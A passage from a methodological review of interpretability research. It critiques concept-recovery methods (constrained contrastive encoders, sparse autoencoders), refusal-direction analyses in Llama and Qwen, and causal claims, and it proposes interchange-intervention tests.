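Mueller and colleagues also adapted the MCC to on-off features by turning each value of a concept into its own yes-or-no variable, such as "is the sentiment positive?", before computing correlations. Occupation level in the income task would then count as three variables, and an SAE could get credit for a "high income" feature. Sparse shift autoencoders were the best or close to the best of the unsupervised methods, but supervised classifiers still had clearly higher MCCs than any SAE unless two concepts were almost perfectly correlated in the training data. So SAEs are weak at isolating a concept in one feature, though probably less so than the table of Goyal and colleagues suggests.

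### Baselines, tuning and significance

These experiments don't include ordinary contrastive learning. Goyal and colleagues describe the reconstruction baseline as a way to "mimic vanilla contrastive learning without constraints", but a reconstruction loss favours codes that explain the most variance, while InfoNCE favours codes that capture what the two members of a pair have in common. With pairs of biographies from the same behaviour class, InfoNCE might well have kept gender and occupation level better than reconstruction did. The results therefore don't show that the constraint improves on ordinary contrastive learning, although there are good theoretical reasons to expect that InfoNCE would leave the axes undetermined for most kinds of pairs.

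The comparison also lacks a baseline trained on prediction alone. As Goyal and colleagues describe it, the constrained objective consists of a prediction loss and a contrastive loss, with no reconstruction. Moving from the second method to the third therefore both adds the constraint and removes the reconstruction term. Removing reconstruction probably matters little for D, since prediction alone has no preferred axes either, but it could matter a lot for informativeness, where it might account for part of the improvement from 0.84 to 0.98.

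Another useful test would be to run ICA on a code trained for prediction. If such a code is an affine mixture of the concepts, ICA might separate them without any new loss. It would fail on the synthetic data, where the concepts are Gaussian, but it might work on the biographies, where gender and occupation level are far from Gaussian. If ICA did as well as the constraint there, the case for the constraint would be weaker.

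Goyal and colleagues used concept labels to choose the bottleneck's depth and width, so the biography table shows how well the method does when such labels are available. They searched over 16 combinations but don't report how much D varies among them. The labels hardly matter if most combinations reach 0.8, but the method isn't really unsupervised if only two or three do.

Goyal and colleagues divided the test data into five parts, computed the scores on each part and compared the methods with t-tests. All five parts go through the same trained encoder, so the tests measure how much the scores depend on the choice of test examples, not how much they would change if the encoder were trained again from another random start. The random start was a large source of variation in the 12,000 models of Locatello and colleagues. It is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between MCCs of 0.05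 and 0.86, which was repeated on three language models, but it could easily explain the gap between 0.86 and 0.89.

Finally, all the data with known concepts satisfy the one-concept assumption, because Goyal and colleagues built the classes that way. A natural next test would violate the assumption by increasing degrees, for example with a rule under which some changes of behaviour require two concepts to change together. An analyst of a real model cannot arrange the classes so that the assumption holds, so how quickly D falls in such cases would matter more to them than another high score on the income layout.

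## Whether the recovered concepts drive the behaviour

High scores on labelled data show that a code matches the labels, but not that the language model uses those concepts to produce its answers. In the biography experiment of Goyal and colleagues, a formula computed the answers from gender and occupation, so even a perfect code would not be evidence of what determines Llama's own answers to the income question. Finding that out requires an intervention that changes one concept while holding the others fixed, to see whether the answer changes.

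### Decoding, prediction and causal effect

Suppose a model answers "yes" for every lawyer and "no" for every painter, regardless of how the biography is written. In the dataset, 95% of the lawyers' biographies are formal and 95% of the painters' are informal. A one-dimensional bottleneck learns to output writing style. Its code matches both the occupation and the model's answer for 95% of the people. But if someone rewrites a painter's informal biography in formal prose, the code flips and the model still answers "no".

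The table compares style with three other properties. The last is the currency in the question, which is always dollars in this dataset. Asking about a six-figure salary in yen instead would change many answers.

| Property | A classifier can decode it | It predicts the answer | Changing it changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Yes | Yes, always | Yes |
| Writing style | Yes | Yes, 95% of the time | No |
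| Home town | Yes | No | No |
| Currency | No, because it never varies | No, because it never varies | Yes |

A concept can therefore be decodable without being predictive, predictive without being causal, and causal without being either.

With unlimited data and a good enough encoder, the prediction loss would be lower for occupation than for style, since style is wrong 5% of the time. A real encoder might still learn style if style is easier to extract. If style matched occupation perfectly, the loss would be the same for both. Style would then also meet the condition for a mediating concept, c ⊥ x | z, because once the style is known, the rest of the text adds nothing to the prediction. That condition describes the data, so it can't distinguish a cause from a perfect correlate.

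Real probes have the same problem. In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues cite experiments in which probes learned random labels, and others in which a property's decodability did not correlate with its importance to the model's task.

### Refusals in Llama and Qwen

Goyal and colleagues also applied their method to a behaviour that comes from the model itself, the refusal of requests. They used 1,500 prompts:

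- 500 harmful prompts from four collections (MaliciousInstruct, HarmBench, AdvBench and TDC2023);
- 500 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions;
- 500 pseudo-harmful prompts from OR-Bench, which look harmful but aren't. "How do I kill a Python process?" would be an example of this kind.

For each prompt, they estimated the probability that Llama-3.1-8B would refuse, using common refusal phrases such as "I am sorry" and "I cannot". They clustered these probabilities into three behaviour classes, high, medium and low, and trained a two-dimensional code using the classes but not the three kinds of prompt. They then plotted the codes, coloured by kind of prompt.

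| Objective | Plot of the codes |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Doesn't distinguish the three kinds of prompt |
| Reconstruction and prediction | Three clusters; harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts differ in both dimensions, as do pseudo-harmful and harmless ones |
| Constrained contrastive | Clusters aligned with the axes |

Goyal and colleagues interpret the first axis of the last plot as harmfulness and the second as topic. This is intuitive, since pseudo-harmful prompts resemble harmful ones in topic but are harmless. The results for Qwen-7B were similar.

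The plots show that the behaviour classes helped the encoder find differences between kinds of prompt that reconstruction missed. They are much weaker evidence for the two named concepts. Nobody knows the true concepts behind these refusals, so the recovered concepts can't be scored against them, and the names are based on visual inspection. Goyal and colleagues could have asked people to rate each prompt for harmfulness and topic, then correlated the ratings with the two dimensions.

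Another weakness is that the study uses only three classes, the minimum for linear recovery of two concepts. With so few classes, aligned cluster centres are easy to produce. For example, a linear map can send the points (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 3) to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that two of the three pairs differ along a single axis. An affine map can do the same for the class centres of any two-dimensional code, whatever its dimensions mean, unless the centres lie on a line. A fourth class would make the alignment more informative, because an affine map can't send four points in a plane to arbitrary positions.

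It isn't even clear that the behaviour needs two concepts. The three classes are ranges of a single number, the probability of refusal. Suppose one underlying quantity t, how objectionable a prompt looks, is −1 for the low class, 0 for the medium class and 1 for the high class. The code (max(t, 0), min(t, 0)) bends this line into a corner:

| Refusal class | t | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −1 | (0, −1) |
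| Medium | 0 | (0, 0) |
| High | 1 | (1, 0) |

A linear predictor with constant terms can separate the classes, and neighbouring classes differ along one axis. The objective encourages a bend in the plot because it requires the guessed shifts to span both dimensions. A similar plot could therefore appear whether there is one concept or two.

The prompts' origins are a possible confounder, like writing style in the income example. The three kinds of prompt come from different collections and probably also differ in length and phrasing. An encoder could separate them partly by these differences.

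The data also contain few if any harmful requests on ordinary topics, such as a request for a friendly birthday message that tricks a relative into revealing a bank password, though they contain the other three combinations of harmfulness and topic. Prompts like this would test the interpretation. If the axes are harmfulness and topic, they should land near the harmful prompts on the first axis and near the prompts on ordinary topics on the second. Checking this wouldn't require retraining anything.

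Even a correct prediction would not show that the recovered concepts drive the behaviour. The preprint reports no intervention on either model, and Goyal and colleagues leave steering to future work. For now, "harmfulness" and "topic" are plausible names for two directions that help predict refusal.

### Changing one feature at a time

Mueller and colleagues found that the features of their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look separate in correlational tests, but that intervening on them can have widespread side effects. They could also control how often two concept values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together by repeating some of their grammar-generated sentences more often in the training data.

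These correlations hindered finding the concepts less than one might fear. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of supervised probes did not change until the correlation exceeded 0.5, and that of sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) did not change even at a correlation of 1. Mueller and colleagues say that SSAE theory predicts this, which is puzzling because the theory requires some pairs of texts in which one concept changes without the other.

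For the interventions, they took the feature most correlated with each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. A probe on the model's final layer then measured how the log-odds of every concept value changed. They defined two scores:

- **Selectivity** is a feature's effect on its own concept value, divided by the sum of its effects on the values of all other concepts.
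- **Independence** is the effect on a concept value of its own feature, divided by the sum of the effects of the other concepts' features.

Both use absolute effects, and higher is better. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Correlation in training | Pythia-70M: independence | Pythia-70M: selectivity | Gemma-2-2B: independence | Gemma-2-2B: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
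| ReLU SAE | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK SAE | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK SAE | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the side effects add up to about three and a half times the intended effect. But that sum covers seven to nine other values, so the typical side effect is roughly 0.4 times the intended one. For a selectivity of 0.84, it is roughly 0.15 times. Steering did raise the intended concept, and the best individual features were much more selective than the averages, with one SSAE feature for Pythia reaching 1.29. Still, an auditor who changed a "science" feature and saw a different answer couldn't be sure that science was the reason.

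Choosing features by correlation may be part of the problem. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work which found that most features that detect a concept in the input do not control it in the output. They therefore repeated the test with features chosen by their estimated effect on the probe. The effects were larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

Another experiment tested whether the side effects come from interactions between features. If they did, changing two features at once should have a different effect from the sum of the two separate changes. It almost never did, and the separate effects predicted the joint effect with an R² of at least 0.98 for every method. So each feature affects several concepts on its own, and two features can act independently even when neither is selective.

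If effects are this close to additive, an analyst might be able to cancel the side effects. Suppose feature a changes two concepts by (1, 0.4) and feature b changes them by (0.3, 1). Applying a and subtracting 0.4 times b gives (0.88, 0), which changes only the first concept. Mueller and colleagues didn't try this, and the method needs labels for every concept the analyst wants to leave unchanged.

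The SSAE results need separate treatment because Mueller and colleagues trained the SSAEs on the final layer, where the probe also sits, and the other SAEs on a middle layer. For the SSAEs, no part of the network lies between the change and the measurement, so the result depends only on the angle between the SSAE's direction and the probe's weights. Additivity therefore follows from linear algebra. It is more interesting for the middle-layer SAEs, where it is an empirical finding about the rest of the network.

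The tests have other limits. They use simple sentences and only four concepts, and they measure a probe's log-odds as a proxy for what the model would write. Intervening at five times the highest observed activation is also drastic, and may create activations that no real text produces.

### Stating what a claim estimates

Joshi and colleagues propose that an interpretability claim should name the quantity it estimates, the interventions it considers, and the alternatives that the evidence can't distinguish. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly recommends checking whether the available observations or interventions determine a unique answer to the causal question.

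To classify the evidence, Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions. In the case of refusal, it has these rungs:

1. **Association.** Activations at some layer predict whether the model refuses. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable there.
2. **Intervention.** Overwriting those activations changes the refusal rate. This supports a causal claim about the prompts tested, but doesn't show that the analyst has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect extends to new kinds of prompt.
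3. **Counterfactual.** For one particular prompt that the model answered, a specific change to the activations would have made it refuse.

Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder doesn't establish a claim on the next. Joshi and colleagues place activation swaps on the second rung, intervention, because a counterfactual also requires a model of what stays fixed in the individual case. This seems too strict for some questions about a network's internals. The network is a known, deterministic program until it samples a token, so an analyst can answer a counterfactual question about one activation by rerunning the same prompt with that activation changed and everything else kept the same. Counterfactual questions about concepts are harder. Answering "Would the answer have been different if this person had been a man?" requires knowing which activations would have changed, which an analyst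 has to assume when making a swap.

The table applies their scheme to one tempting claim for each kind of objective.

| Objective and tempting claim | Quantity estimated | Interventions considered | Alternatives left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction: "dimension 1 is gender" | Error in rebuilding activations | None | Any invertible remixing of the code |
| Sparse reconstruction: "this feature is the model's concept of a lawyer" | Error and sparsity | None | Other sparse dictionaries; features that later layers ignore |
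| Prediction: "these dimensions determine the answer" | Probability of each class given the code | None | Affine mixtures; correlates such as writing style |
| Ordinary contrastive: "the code contains the concepts that matter" | How much more often two texts form a pair than chance would predict | Changes to the text, such as paraphrasing, without regard to the answer | Mixtures of the preserved concepts; concepts that don't affect the answer |
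| Constrained contrastive: "harmfulness and topic drive refusal" | Class probabilities, and fit to one-axis shifts between classes | None on the model; only differences between existing prompts | Other axes that fit three classes; a single bent quantity; differences between collections |

An identifiability theorem doesn't by itself show that the recovered concepts drive the model's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues make this point about sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), whose guarantee covers the representation but not its role in the model's computation. If a theorem assumes that the recovered variables are mediators, we need separate evidence to show that they are.

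If adding a vector reliably makes a model refuse, the vector can be used to control refusal, but other vectors may work equally well, and the model may never use this one on ordinary prompts. The name given to a direction also depends on which examples were compared to find it. If the honest answers in a dataset are also more formal, the direction could equally be called "honesty" or "formality" until someone tests it on data where honest answers are not more formal.

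Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording could be read as a stronger causal claim than the method supported, as when a paper uses a probe and concludes that the model "encodes" a concept. The figure fell to 47% when they made allowance for conventional phrases such as "the circuit". These are rough estimates because language models did the annotation and agreed only moderately. The percentages measure how a reader could interpret a claim, not whether the finding is wrong.

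### An interchange test for a recovered concept

An interchange intervention can test a recovered concept inside the model by replacing the concept's value with its value from another example. Goyal and colleagues' encoder needs two changes before it can be tested this way.

The encoder is trained on the final layer, after which the model only converts activations into token scores, so an edit there would test only that last step. The analyst should train the encoder on an earlier layer, and preferably on several. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tests internal directions for 50 concepts by adding them to activations at five depths between 20% and 95% of the network. It also splits a direction's causal effect into the three factors named in its title, so a weak effect can have more than one cause.

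The encoder also provides no way to turn a changed code back into activations, since it only maps activations to codes. A numerical search could find the smallest change to the activations that produces the desired code, but that change might rely on quirks of the encoder and not alter anything the model uses. It is safer to average over real texts. To change dimension 1 while keeping dimension 2 fixed, the analyst finds two groups of biographies that match in dimension 2 but differ in dimension 1, and adds the difference between their average activations.

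The test could then run as follows:

1. Write down which behaviour class each combination of concepts should produce, before looking at any results.
2. Choose a base and a source biography that the encoder hasn't seen.
3. Run the model on both and compute their codes.
4. Edit the base's activations so that one dimension takes the source's value and the other keeps its own.
5. Let the remaining layers run, and record the class of the new answer.
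6. Repeat for many pairs, and count how often the class matches the prediction.

How much the test can show depends on the choice of pairs. Suppose the analyst believes that a dimension represents occupation, but it actually represents writing style. If the base is an informal biography of a painter and the source is a formal biography of a lawyer, the swap may still change the answer to "yes", because formal biographies are mostly of lawyers and the average difference between formal and informal ones therefore includes some occupation. It is better to use a formal biography of a painter as the base and an informal biography of a lawyer as the source. The answer should then become "yes" if the dimension represents occupation. If it represents style, the answer should stay "no", because the swap moves the activations towards informal prose and therefore towards painters.

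The pairs also need to be balanced between those where swapping gender should change the class and those where it shouldn't. The class should change only when the base has a medium-income occupation and the source has the other gender, which is one pair in six if the six combinations of gender and occupation level are equally common. An edit that does nothing would then match the prediction 83% of the time, compared with 50% on a balanced set.

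The estimated success rate is also subject to sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 independent pairs are enough to estimate it to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Sequential methods can need far fewer. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee) gives confidence intervals that stay valid while the analyst keeps adding tests. In experiments on image classifiers and GPT-2 Small, a version that adapts to the variance reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30. The method also makes explicit how much a result depends on the choice of interventions.

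Two comparisons make the result easier to interpret. One replaces all the activations at the chosen layer and token positions with those from the source, which should produce the source's answer. The other rewrites the base text so that only the concept changes.

| Swapping the recovered dimension | Replacing the whole layer | Rewriting the text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as predicted | Works | Works | The dimension controls the concept at this layer |
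| No effect | Works | Works | The model uses the concept, but the code contains a correlate or the edit is poor |
| No effect | No effect | Works | The edit is at the wrong layer or the wrong tokens |
| Changes the answer | Works | No effect | The edit also changes something else |

A random direction of the same length should have little effect. If it often changes the answer too, the edits are probably so large that they disrupt the model in general.

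Success would show that changing the dimension is enough to change the behaviour for the pairs tested. To test whether the dimension is also necessary, the analyst can remove its variation, for instance by giving every accountant the average value of the gender dimension. If that dimension carries all of gender's influence, men and women should now get the same probability of "yes". A remaining gap would mean that gender also affects the answer through something else, such as other directions in the same layer or tokens that the edit didn't change.

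For the refusal study, the equivalent swap would replace a pseudo-harmful prompt's first coordinate with that of a harmful prompt. If the first axis represents harmfulness and the model uses it, the model should refuse more often. The prompt's topic should stay the same, judging by its second coordinate and any answer the model still gives.
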